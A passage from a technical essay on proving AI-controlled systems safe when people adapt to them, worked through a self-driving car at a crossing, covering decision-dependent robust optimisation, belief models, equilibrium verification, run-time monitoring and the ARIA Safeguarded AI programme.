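The upper limit on the share of people who step out is 2% for the old traffic and 10% for a car that always gives way. The car fails to stop for 50 in every 100,000 people who step out, so at setting c the worst-case risk is 50 × (0.02 + 0.08c), or 1 + 4c, failures per 100,000 encounters. The specification allows 2, so the verifier can certify every setting up to c = 0.25.

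The table compares this with two fixed bounds. The true shares are calculated assuming that people follow the logit curve from the structural model of the crossing.

| Setting c | True share | True risk per 100,000 | Risk found with a fixed 2% bound | Risk found with the moving bound | Risk found with a fixed 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
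| 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

With the 2% bound, the verifier passes every setting, relying on a premise that is true only at c = 0. With the 10% bound, it rejects every setting, including the old way of driving, which carries half the permitted risk. Of the three bounds, only the moving one separates safe settings from unsafe ones.

The bound is also safe if the logit curve is right. The curve bends upwards as long as the share is below 50%, so a straight line joining two of its points lies above it between them. This caution makes the verifier reject settings between 0.25 and about 0.42, which the curve would allow.

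### Probabilities, ranges and sets of probabilities

Write x for the decision, ξ for the uncertain quantity and h(x, ξ) for the resulting cost. In the stochastic form of the problem, the modeller knows the probabilities of ξ for each decision, P(x), and looks for the decision with the lowest average cost:

minimise E_{P(x)}[h(x, ξ)].

*Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) lists financial markets, traffic and pricing among the fields where such problems arise. A shop that changes a price, for example, changes the demand it is trying to predict. Performative prediction is the special case in which x is a predictive model and h is its loss.

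In the robust form, the modeller gives a set Ξ(x) of values that ξ might take under decision x, without assigning them probabilities, and requires the constraints to hold for all of them. The moving bound at the crossing is an example, where Ξ(c) runs from 0 to 0.02 + 0.08c.

The distributionally robust form lies between these two. The modeller does not know the probabilities but can say which distributions are plausible under each decision. The optimiser then minimises the worst average cost over that set, written 𝒫(x):

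minimise over x the maximum over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, work out five ways of defining a set of possible distributions that depends on the decision. Some limit the distributions' averages and variances, and others include every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution.

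Suppose the modellers at the crossing trust their bound on the average share over a year, but not on the share for each day. The plausible distributions at c = 0.25 are then all those with an average of at most 4%. Expected collisions over the year depend only on the average, so the verifier can still certify c = 0.25 against a yearly limit. It could not certify c = 0.25 against a daily limit, because the plausible distributions include one in which 8% step out on half the days and nobody does on the others.

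Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested the effect of letting the range of uncertainty depend on the decision in two standard planning problems. In one, a shop sets prices and stock before it knows demand. In the other, a firm decides where to open facilities, and customers are more likely to use a nearby one. Letting the range depend on the decision cut average costs on new data by up to 11% for the shop and 7% for the facilities. The chosen plans looked more expensive on the data used to choose them, but the shop's average disappointment, the amount by which the actual result was worse than the predicted one, shrank by up to 65%, which partly corrects the optimizer's curse. Computing time rose by a factor of 2 to 25 on the larger problems.

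Rahimian and Mehrotra set the strength of the customers' response themselves, as a function of distance or product similarity. A modeller who gets the response wrong would gain less, and might lose.

### Changing the uncertainty or finding out sooner

Much of the early work in this field concerned a different kind of dependence, in which the decision affects only when the planner learns something. In 1998 Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff studied a manufacturer who makes an item in several sizes and learns what each size costs to produce only by producing it. Goel and Grossmann later applied the idea to offshore gas, where a company learns how much a field holds only after installing a platform there.

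These problems are awkward because a plan cannot use information the planner does not yet have, so if two possible futures look identical so far, the plan must be the same in both. In an ordinary planning problem, the modeller knows in advance when each pair of futures will become distinguishable and can write the rules down once. In the gas problem, this depends on where the company drills, so the rules have to switch on and off with the decisions. *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs* (Goel and Grossmann, 2005) tested a method for such problems on the manufacturer's example. With only seven sizes, seven periods and 64 possible futures, the model had 181,939 constraints.

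Drilling can reveal how much gas is in a field but does not change the amount, whereas a lower price changes how many people want to buy. Zhang and Feng (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, make this distinction and add a third kind of decision, which determines whether an uncertain quantity matters. For example, if the operator sends its cars by another road, it no longer matters how many people would have stepped out in front of them. Zhang and Feng treat learning as narrowing the range without changing the underlying distribution.

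A trial of the car at a crossing, with c set to 0.3, shows the operator how many people step out at that setting and also teaches people that the car gives way. An operator who treated the trial like a test well would assume that pedestrians return to their old habits when it ends. The rest of this section covers decisions that change the uncertainty itself, because that is how a policy makes a behavioural model false.

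### Removing the worst case

A robust constraint has to hold for every value in a range, which usually means infinitely many inequalities. Linear programming, the theory of optimising under straight-line constraints, provides a way to replace them with a few. Suppose the range is

Ξ(x) = {ξ : Wξ ≤ Ux},

where each row of the matrices W and U gives one straight-line limit on ξ. One entry of x can be fixed at 1, so that the limits may include constants. The requirement is that

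ξ·y ≤ b for every ξ in Ξ(x),

where y is a second list of decisions that multiply the uncertain quantities. At the crossing, ξ is the share s, and y is k, the number of times the car fails to stop per 100,000 people who step out. The limit b is 2, and the rows say that s ≤ 0.02 + 0.08c and −s ≤ 0.

Now attach a multiplier, zero or larger, to each row, and choose the multipliers π so that the weighted rows add up to exactly ξ·y on the left. In symbols, Wᵀπ = y. Then, for every ξ in the range,

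ξ·y = π·(Wξ) ≤ π·(Ux).

Any such π therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that, when the range is not empty and the worst case is finite, the smallest of these bounds equals the worst case. The whole family of inequalities holds if and only if somebody can find a π with

π·(Ux) ≤ b, Wᵀπ = y and π ≥ 0.

The uncertain quantity has disappeared. At the crossing there is one multiplier for each row, and the first minus the second must equal k. The smallest bound comes from setting the second to zero, which leaves

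k(0.02 + 0.08c) ≤ 2.

With k = 50, this gives c ≤ 0.25 again.

The new constraint contains products of π and x, and the optimiser has to find both. If the range were fixed, Ux would be a list of constants and the constraint would be as simple as the old ones. In the crossing example, suppose the engineers can improve the brakes as well as choose c. A car with k = 50 and c = 0.25 just meets the limit, and so does a car with k = 20 that always gives way. Halfway between them, at k = 35 and c = 0.625, the worst risk is 35 × 0.07 = 2.45, which is over the limit. So a mixture of two permitted designs may not be permitted, which breaks an assumption that fast methods for linear problems rely on.

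These two designs also show that options with the same worst case can differ in real risk. The verifier finds a worst-case risk of 2 for both, but on the logit curve the real risk is 1.5 for the first and 2.0 for the second. Bomze and Gabl (2022), in *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, give a similar example with three routes that all take 4 units of time at worst, but 3, 2 and 1 at best. They propose breaking such ties by comparing the options' other qualities.

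### How hard the search is

The products can make the problem hard to solve. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2016) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof encodes a well-known logic puzzle in the range of uncertainty. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every statement in a list of statements such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false".

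Nohadani and Sharma represent each letter by a decision between 0 and 1, and each statement by an uncertain quantity no larger than 1. For the statement "A is true, B is true or C is false", the quantity can be no smaller than any of x_A, x_B and 1 − x_C. The optimiser chooses the decisions that make the smallest possible total of these quantities as large as possible. That total reaches the number of statements only if at least one part of every statement is true. Anyone who could always solve the optimisation quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

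This difficulty affects designing the policy much more than checking it. Once the policy is fixed, x and y are just numbers, and finding the worst case is an ordinary linear program. The multipliers then serve as a short certificate. For the car with k = 50 and c = 0.25, a checker needs only to confirm that 50 × 0.04 = 2. This would suit an AI system that proposes policies by methods nobody can follow, as long as its effects fit a linear model. The effects of a car in a town mostly do not fit one.

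The search itself becomes manageable if the decisions that shape the range are on-off choices. The product of a multiplier π and an on-off decision x is either 0 or π. The modeller can replace it with a new variable w that satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≤ π, w ≤ Mx and w ≥ π − M(1 − x),

where M is some number at least as large as π can ever be. If x = 0, the third condition forces w to be 0. If x = 1, the second and fourth force it to be π. All the constraints are linear again, and the result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial software exists. The worst-case difficulty remains, but the software can often discard whole groups of combinations without trying each one.

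A solver discards candidate decisions by solving easier versions of the problem in which x may be a fraction, and how well this works depends heavily on the constant M in the four conditions that make w stand in for the product πx. If π = 50 and x = 0.5, the true product is 25. With M = 50, the conditions force w to be exactly 25. With M = 1,000, they allow anything from 0 to 50, so the easier version is of little use as a guide to the real problem. Nohadani and Sharma found a tighter formulation for the case where each decision only lowers the upper limit on an uncertain quantity.

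Feng, Feng and Zhang (2020), in *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty*, confirm that the same approach with continuous decisions leads to a nonconvex problem, where a mixture of permitted designs may not itself be permitted. An operator could avoid this by choosing exactly one setting from a short list, such as c = 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

Nohadani and Sharma illustrate their method with a traveller on a road network, where any road may turn out to be up to 50% longer than normal, though not all of them at once. The route that is normally shortest has a length of 95 but could reach 127. The best route for the worst case is normally 97.4 long and at most 110.15. If the traveller can also pay to improve one road, so that it is at most 10% longer than normal, another route becomes best, with a normal length of 95.3 and a worst case of 108.1. Improving the road narrows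 the range of uncertainty. At the crossing, a car that gives way more readily widens the range, and an optimiser that ignored this would account only for the benefits of giving way.

### Making the range fixed again

Sometimes a change of variables removes the dependence. Zhang and Feng's simplest case is a quantity that lies between 0 and x. Writing it as x times z, where z lies between 0 and 1, gives a range that is the same for every decision. At the crossing,

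s = (0.02 + 0.08c) z, with z between 0 and 1.

The verifier can now treat z as ordinary uncertainty and set it to its worst value, 1. The decision then appears in the formula for the risk instead of in the range. This works while k is fixed, but if the engineers also choose k, the formula again contains the awkward product of k and c.

A similar step works for probabilities. We can model each pedestrian as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and stepping out if it is below the share of pedestrians who step out at the car's current setting. The setting then changes the threshold but not the distribution of the draws. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) describes recent work that rewrites problems in this way so that standard sampling methods can solve them.

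Another method keeps the old data and reweights them, which mathematicians call a change of measure. If 2% step out in the old traffic and 10% would do so at c = 1, each recorded person who stepped out counts 5 times, and each who waited counts 0.92 times. The weighted averages then describe behaviour under the new policy. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such transformations work only in some cases, and that each existing solution method suits particular classes of problem.

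All three versions require the modeller to know in advance how people respond. The formula for s includes the 0.08, the moving threshold is the same thing as the response map, and calculating the weight of 5 requires knowing the 10%.

### Where the range comes from

Nohadani and Sharma say that modellers can use data or the context of the application to estimate how decisions affect the range of uncertainty. This is harder for human behaviour than for roads. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* describes systematically designing sets of the right size, with guarantees on new data, as a core open challenge.

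A modeller cannot estimate the slope of 0.08 from records made before deployment, because they do not show how much pedestrians fear the traffic. If the modeller allowed every logit curve that fits the old 2%, the curves could include any amount of fear, and for any c above zero, almost everybody would step out under some of them. The range would then be 0 to 100%, and only c = 0 would pass.

A modeller with data from more than one setting can do better. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) collects all the response models that fit the data well and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result across them. It reports improvements in pricing and in choosing which products to stock. At the crossing, a verifier that covered all four assumed forms of choice compared earlier could certify 0.41, or less after allowing for sampling error. But this protection covers only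 the curves that someone thought to include.

The moving bound certifies less, 0.25, and rests on different assumptions. It requires a reliable figure for c = 1, perhaps from a similar town where such cars already run, and a response that bends upwards. A straight line through two known points is then a safe bound only between them.

People might also respond quickly at first and slowly later, if most regular users notice even a small change. Suppose the share is 0.02 + 0.08√c, which also runs from 2% to 10%. At c = 0.25 it is 6%, so the true risk of a setting that the verifier has certified is 3 per 100,000. If the modellers know only that the share never falls as c rises, the safe upper limit for every setting above zero is 10%, and the verifier can certify none of them. The endpoints are the same in all these cases, so the car passes verification only because of the shape assumed between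 them.

The slope can be wrong too. If the bound is 0.02 + εc, the verifier certifies settings up to 0.02/ε.

| Slope ε | Highest certified setting |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.125 |

The slope is the sensitivity of the response map, restricted to one measure of behaviour, and experiments supply only lower bounds on it.

The method therefore still makes an assumption about behaviour, but now expresses it in the shape of the range. The original 2% was a claim about the old traffic that the modellers applied to every policy. The moving bound is a claim about every policy from c = 0 to c = 1, which is broader but more transparent, because an auditor can see the assumption and dispute it. It is also easier to refute, since the bound is wrong if 5% of people step out at c = 0.25, whatever the reason.

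The bound has to be correct only for the settings that the verifier accepts. If half the pedestrians never notice what the car does, for example, the share at c = 1 could be 12.9%, above the bound's 10%. This error does no harm, because the verifier rejects c = 1 either way.

One way to separate the engineering from the claim about people is to ask how wide a range the car can tolerate. With the current brakes, that range is 0 to 4% at every setting, and it does not depend on how pedestrians behave. The behavioural claim is then that Ξ(c) fits inside that range. *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (2015) goes further and optimises the range itself. This is easy with one share but intractable over arbitrary ranges, so the method searches only a few convenient families of shapes.

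Even a correct bound may depend on the wrong inputs. This one depends only on the current setting, so it gives the same limit for a crossing where the car arrived yesterday and one where it gave way every time for a year before the operator made it more cautious. People at the second crossing will not immediately forget that the car used to give way. Feng and colleagues allow the range at each stage to depend on decisions made at earlier stages, which could represent this memory. If boldness never fades, the limit depends on the highest setting people have experienced, so a car that has once run at c = 1 still faces a limit of 10% after the operator turns it down to 0.25. The backup policy meant to restore safety would then fail verification too, unless the car also brakes better.

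## How can a verified world model represent people who adapt?

A bound that depends only on the car's current setting doesn't account for what people have learned about the car. A richer world model can track what they have learned, or it can represent what they want and predict their responses from that. These options differ in what they assume about people, what a verifier can prove with them, and how hard they are to build and check, but all must meet the same condition.

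### The coverage condition

Let Ξ(π) be the set of behaviours that the world model allows when policy π is in use. The verifier approves π only if the risk stays within the limit for every behaviour in that set. If the rest of the model is right, the proof also holds on the street as long as

D(π) ∈ Ξ(π) for every policy π that the verifier may approve.

The set for each policy has to include what people would really do under that policy. When the verifier checks the set, it then also checks people's real behaviour. The original proof at the crossing did not meet this condition, because its set contained only the 2% figure, whatever the policy.

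The condition is harder to meet when people adapt slowly, because their behaviour under a single policy is then a sequence, such as 2% in the first week, 5% after a month and 10% after a year, and the set has to contain the whole sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that using powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that such shifts will happen. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system calls for a conservative over-approximation of the system's effects where feasible, but modellers still have to find one for people.

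### A fixed set of behaviours

A nondeterministic model that uses the same set of possibilities for all policies needs no theory of how people learn. If the model allows any share from 0 to 10% at every encounter, it includes every path the share could take within those limits, whether pedestrians grow bolder in a week or in a year, or grow bolder and then forget. The modeller assumes only that the share stays in that range under any policy that passes verification.

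No setting passes under this range with the present brakes. If engineers improved the brakes until the car failed to stop for at most 1 in 5,000 of the people who stepped out, every setting would pass, and nobody would need to know how pedestrians respond below 10%. But the operator would have to cut the car's failure rate by more than half, even if the share in fact stays at 2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend representing people with sets partly because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They say such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

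Modellers can use predictions to shrink the set, but this can break the coverage condition. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) simulates a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a junction. At each moment the driver can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the analysis includes only the choices to which a predictive model gives a probability of at least 0.27. Without some such limit, the driver could abandon their goal altogether, and the worst case would be extremely pessimistic. However, the limit excludes a choice with a probability of 0.2, which drivers would make one time in five if the model is right. A proof about real drivers would need a much lower cut-off.

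### A set that changes with the policy

An ordinary Markov decision process, in which only the current state and action affect what happens next, can represent a pedestrian who reacts to the car in front of her, for example by stepping back when it does not slow down. It is not enough if she reacts to the car's policy, the rule it follows, because what she has learned about that rule over the past year may change how she responds to the same action now. Performative reinforcement learning lets the probabilities of what happens next depend on the whole policy, and decision-dependent sets do the same for the range of behaviour the model allows.

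Checking one policy is no harder than before. The modeller works out the probabilities or the range for that policy and gives them to an ordinary verifier. Most of the work is specifying how people would respond to every policy that might pass, including policies nobody has tried. The modeller also has to decide which features of a policy people respond to. At the crossing, the number c stands for everything the car does. A car that brakes early and gently could have the same c as one that brakes late and hard, so the model would give them the same range, although pedestrians might trust the first much sooner.

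The resulting proof covers people whose response has settled. It also covers people who are still learning if they start out more cautious than they end up, but it doesn't cover people who remember a higher setting.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Modellers can represent memory by adding it to the state, the list of quantities that the model tracks from one moment to the next. Bajcsy and colleagues do this for a robot that learns about people. Their state combines the person's position x with the robot's current estimate e of what the person wants. Every action u that the person takes changes both:

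next x = f(x, u)

next e = g(e, x, u).

Here f describes how the person moves, and g is the robot's learning rule. Since g has the same form as an equation of motion, reachability analysis can be used, which calculates the states a system can get to from a given start. Working backwards from the states in which the robot is 90% sure of the person's goal gives the shortest and longest times the robot could take to become that sure.

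They used the worst-case learning time to plan a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver might turn or go straight. A planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout was safe but slow, and ended on average 6.9 metres from its goal. A planner that guarded against both for a third of a second and then committed to one typically collided with the other car when it began with no idea which was likelier, and the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres. When the planner waited for the worst-case learning time before committing, the smallest gap averaged at least 0.54 metres whatever the car had believed at first, and the car ended 2.3 to 5.3 metres from its goal. These are simulations with one driver and two possible goals. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), an earlier paper by several of the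 same researchers, also tested a similar joint state on hardware and found that it allowed robust planning even when the model of the person was inaccurate.

In this work the robot does the learning, and the person's actions are the input. To represent people who adapt, a modeller has to add what the person believes about the robot. The crossing shows how this would work. Let b now stand for pedestrians' belief about how readily the car gives way, on the same scale as c. It starts at 0, because people expect the car to behave like the old traffic, and each encounter moves it a tenth of the way towards the car's real setting:

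next b = b + 0.1(c − b).

The share who step out is 0.02 + 0.08b, which is the formula from the moving bound with people's belief, b, in place of the car's setting. For simplicity, suppose all pedestrians have met the car equally often.

| Encounters so far | Share at c = 1 | Share at c = 0.3 | Share at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
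| 3 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 18 | 8.8% | 4.04% | 3.7% |
| Long run | 10% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

With c = 1, the share passes the 4% limit at the third encounter, so a verifier approves the car if it looks only two encounters ahead but rejects it if it looks further. The share stays within the limit for 17 encounters with c = 0.3, and for 30 with c = 0.26. So the closer c is to its safe limit, the longer a test has to run to expose the problem.

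With c = 0.25 the share never passes 4%, and the verifier can prove this without simulating anything. If b is at most 0.25 before an encounter, its next value, 0.9b + 0.025, is at most 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. Since b starts at 0, it never exceeds 0.25. Computer scientists call a condition that each step preserves, such as b ≤ 0.25, an invariant. The same argument works if people move half or a hundredth of the way towards c at each encounter, so the modeller does not need to know how fast they learn.

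Including belief also shows what can go wrong with the limited deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, in which a system has to pass verification again at the end of each period. Suppose the verifier approves c = 1 for two encounters at a time. Belief reaches 0.19 by the end of the first period. A verifier that starts from this value will reject a second period, but one that assumes belief is 0 again will approve c = 1 every time. The operator cannot observe belief directly but can estimate it from the share. For example, a share of 3.5% implies a belief of about 0.19.

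The model can also be used to calculate how long boldness lasts. After the car has run at c = 1 for long enough, belief is close to 1. If the operator then makes the car behave like the old traffic, belief falls by a tenth of its current value at each encounter and takes 14 encounters to drop below 0.25. A commuter might meet the car that often in a few weeks, while an occasional visitor might take years.

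These results depend on assumptions that the modellers might get wrong. The proof for c = 0.25 requires that belief never moves past the car's real setting, that boldness depends only on belief, and that everyone starts out cautious. People from a town where such cars always give way would arrive with a belief near 1. If such newcomers always make up 5% of pedestrians, the share settles at 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 4.3%, and the proof fails.

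The other difficulty is computation. The state in the junction example has four dimensions, two for the driver's position, one for the heading and one for the robot's estimate. A grid with 100 points in each dimension has 100 million points, and adding the driver's belief about the robot would make it 10 billion. Bajcsy and colleagues restricted themselves to problems with few dimensions, and hoped that approximate methods would extend the analysis to larger ones. An invariant makes the grid unnecessary, but somebody has to find one. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that Ammann wrote for ARIA's programme in May 2026 as its new director, proposes that AI systems search for certificates such as invariants, which are often hard to find but take much less computation to check.

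### People who choose their best response

A modeller can also leave out the learning and assume that people already respond to the policy as well as they can. The model is then a game in which each person has preferences over what happens and chooses a strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Ordinary model checking automatically tests whether a system satisfies a property by considering every run the system could produce. Gutierrez (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, describes rational verification, which considers only the runs that can arise when the players' strategies form an equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) argues that covering every run can be too strong a requirement, and sometimes an inappropriate one, because strategic players would never produce some of them. *Rational verification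 and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) lists human users among the possible components of such systems.

Modelling people as players in a game lets a verifier calculate how they would respond to an untried policy. If the policy changes, the players' best choices change with it, as in a structural model. But the modeller has to know people's preferences and assume that they act on those preferences without error.

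The crossing shows what happens if they don't. Let c be the chance that the car gives way. Suppose that crossing without a wait is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and stepping out in front of a car that does not give way is worth −19. The expected value of stepping out is then c − 19(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.95. At c = 0.9 every pedestrian's best response is to wait, so the verifier calculates a risk of zero and approves the car. If the share of real pedestrians who step out settles at 0.02 + 0.08c instead, 9.2% of them step out and the risk is 4.6 in 100,000, more than twice the limit.

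The proof is still correct about the equilibrium, but it omits runs in which people misjudge the car, are still learning about it, or want something the modellers left out. A check of every run would have included these. The modellers could let some pedestrians ignore their best response. At c = 0.9 the proof still holds if up to 4% do, but the modellers then have to show that no more than 4% will, which is the claim they needed in the first place. They could instead replace the best response with a logit rule, as Bajcsy and colleagues do for drivers and pedestrians. The predictions then depend on how accurately the modellers estimate people's preferences.

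A game may also have several equilibria. Suppose the car chooses its strategy too. Driving on without slowing is worth 2 to its passengers, and giving way is worth nothing to them. If the car drives on when a pedestrian steps out, both sides lose 19. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone if pedestrians step out and the car gives way, or if pedestrians wait and the car drives on.

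*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms that find the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, which in this example is the one where pedestrians wait. That is sensible when designing robots that will all follow the resulting strategies, and robot navigation is one of the paper's test cases. But pedestrians who have learned that the car gives way are in the other equilibrium, so a safety proof has to cover every equilibrium that people might reach.

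Kwiatkowska and colleagues built their algorithms into PRISM-games, a verification tool for games that involve chance. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the tool constructs the whole game before checking it. If ten pedestrians could each hold one of ten levels of belief, the game would have at least 10 billion states. Gutierrez considers the high computational complexity of equilibrium checking a key barrier to its wider use, and studies restricted kinds of specification that might reduce the computation required.

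For the same car with the same brakes, the four representations give different answers.

| Representation | What the modeller assumes | Settings that pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, 0 to 10% | The share stays in the range under every policy | None | Rejects safe policies |
| Set that depends on the policy | The bound is right for each approved setting, and people do not remember higher ones | Up to 0.25 | A response for every policy that might pass |
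| Belief in the state | How belief moves, and how it affects behaviour | Up to 0.25 if people start out cautious | The number of states |
| Game in equilibrium | People's preferences, and perfect responses to the policy | Any below 0.95 | Omits people who are not in equilibrium |

### Responses that nobody listed

A broader objection to all four is that people and institutions can invent responses that are not on any list. If the car at the crossing always gives way, the town council might remove the traffic lights, or a nearby school might tell its pupils to use that crossing. A modeller who had listed only changes in calling and texting habits would have missed the man in Nairobi's lending market who used 30 SIM cards. A game with a fixed list of moves has the same gap as a fixed set of behaviours, because a new move changes the game.

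Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general form of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to model it accurately enough. They add that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

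The argument from planning is weak when applied to people's responses. A planner needs only one plan that works, and can change it when somebody does something unexpected, whereas a verifier has to cover every response in advance. For example, a good driver can cross an unfamiliar city without being able to list everything the other drivers might do.

The argument about explicit assumptions is stronger. An operator who tests the car for a month and then declares it safe is assuming that people will keep behaving as they did that month, but doesn't have to write this down. With a world model, the assumption is written down, and a regulator can challenge it. This helps only with assumptions that somebody thought to write down. The list of pedestrian behaviours, for example, doesn't include the council's decision about the traffic lights. The list still implies that nothing outside it will happen,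 so an operator can watch for events that contradict this.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues want the run-time monitor to act predictively, before an assumption has failed completely, and the backup system to bring the moving car to a safe state. The backup would have a shorter safety specification than the main system, and its world model would make weaker assumptions. Ammann's thesis describes a similar design, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of the main controller, the monitor and the backup. Covering them together matters because the system runs on a false assumption until the monitor detects the failure.

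Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how quickly a robot can detect that its model of one person is wrong. Their simulated robot expects a pedestrian in a bookshop to walk towards the door, and it must become 90% sure that this model does not explain what she is doing. Even if she moves in the most revealing way possible, this takes between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where she starts. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 12 to 38 metres in that time. Detection is faster in open space near the door, where she can walk away from it, than in a cramped corner, where every possible step is ambiguous. Detection also takes longer if the robot begins with high confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious around people in confined spaces.

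Noticing a change in a whole population takes many encounters. Suppose the share has been p and jumps to q. If the monitor may raise a false alarm about once in every N encounters, the average delay before it detects the change is roughly

ln(N) / K, where K = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large N, no monitor can do much better than this. With N = 10,000, p = 2% and q = 10%, K is 0.084 and the delay is about 9.2/0.084, or 110 encounters. The operator also has to decide whether the monitor should treat any rise above the old 2% as suspicious or accept every share up to the 4% that the proof allows.

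| New share | Delay if 2% is normal | Delay if up to 4% is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 840 encounters | 46,000 encounters |
| 5% | 570 | 7,600 |
| 10% | 110 | 270 |

The first monitor is much faster, but it will also stop a car when the share of pedestrians has shifted to 3%, which is harmless. The second responds only when the premise of the proof has failed, and it can take months to detect a small failure. The belief model settles at a share of 4.4% when c = 0.3. These figures assume a sudden jump, and a gradual change would take longer to detect.

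At the crossing, the delay does little damage. During 7,600 encounters with a share of 5%, the operator should expect 0.19 collisions, compared with the 0.15 that the limit allows. The monitor counts people stepping out, so it has plenty of evidence before anyone is hurt. It would help much less if harm were the first visible sign of the new behaviour. For example, depositors who have learned to watch an AI system's forecasts of a bank run may do nothing unusual until the day they all withdraw their money.

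The backup also has to be safe for people as they are when the alarm sounds, so returning the car to its old way of driving would not be enough. A backup that drives slowly enough to fail only 1 time in 5,000 would meet the limit at once for any share up to 10%. The fixed set is too wide for the main system, but it is practical for a backup because the backup rarely runs. An operator can also let the monitor's data adjust the range automatically, as some conformal methods do by widening their prediction sets after errors.

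### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have working tools for several parts of this problem. Reachability analysis can handle a model of one person with a simple learning rule, and PRISM-games can find equilibria in small games that involve chance. But no published guarantee for a deployed AI system appears to rely on a verified model of a population that learns the system's policy.

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme came closest to funding a verified world model of people who adapt. Nine teams began work on applications in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the projects. One uses probabilistic models and PRISM, the tool that PRISM-games extends, to check AI systems that manage business processes. The other, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate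 millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries through many learning agents that each make local decisions. The researchers say that grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. A guarantee would have to account for households that change when they charge their cars or override their heating once they learn how the system behaves.

The programme has since moved away from such settings. In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then its director, told ARIA that his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the existing application projects will run to completion, perhaps with extensions for a few, but the agency has dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems. It is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In September 2026 ARIA opened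 a further call for security software with machine-checked proofs, which requires applicants to state their assumptions about attackers clearly.

Ammann's thesis still lists robots in human environments, epidemics, energy systems and healthcare among the possible applications, and mentions models of the whole economy. It also calls for a modelling language that can combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller knows a range but not the odds within it. This would help with people who adapt, because a modeller could use a measured failure rate for the brakes and a range for the pedestrians' behaviour in the same proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists more than a dozen theory projects, some active and others closed, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its initial focus is cybersecurity.

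## How can the response to a new policy be measured before full deployment?

Representing people who adapt always requires knowing how strongly they respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a response map. An operator can deploy several models and record the behaviour that follows each one, or assume a compact mathematical form for the response. Most operators have run only one model and have no form they can trust, but they have many records from the model already in service.

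### Records from a single model

Suppose a lender predicts each applicant's chance of default and charges more interest when the prediction is high, which makes default more likely. In this invented example, an applicant's true default rate, in per cent, is x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the lender's prediction and x is the part of the risk that doesn't depend on that prediction. The lender has retrained its model until it is accurate, so it predicts 2x. Applicants with x = 5 receive a prediction of 10%, and 10% of them default.

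The lender is considering a more lenient model that would predict 5% for these applicants. Each of the following explanations fits its records perfectly.

| What drives default | Formula | Rate on record | Rate if the prediction falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the applicant's circumstances | 2x | 10% | 10% |
| Only the prediction | ŷ | 10% | 5% |
| Both (the truth) | x + 0.5ŷ | 10% | 7.5% |

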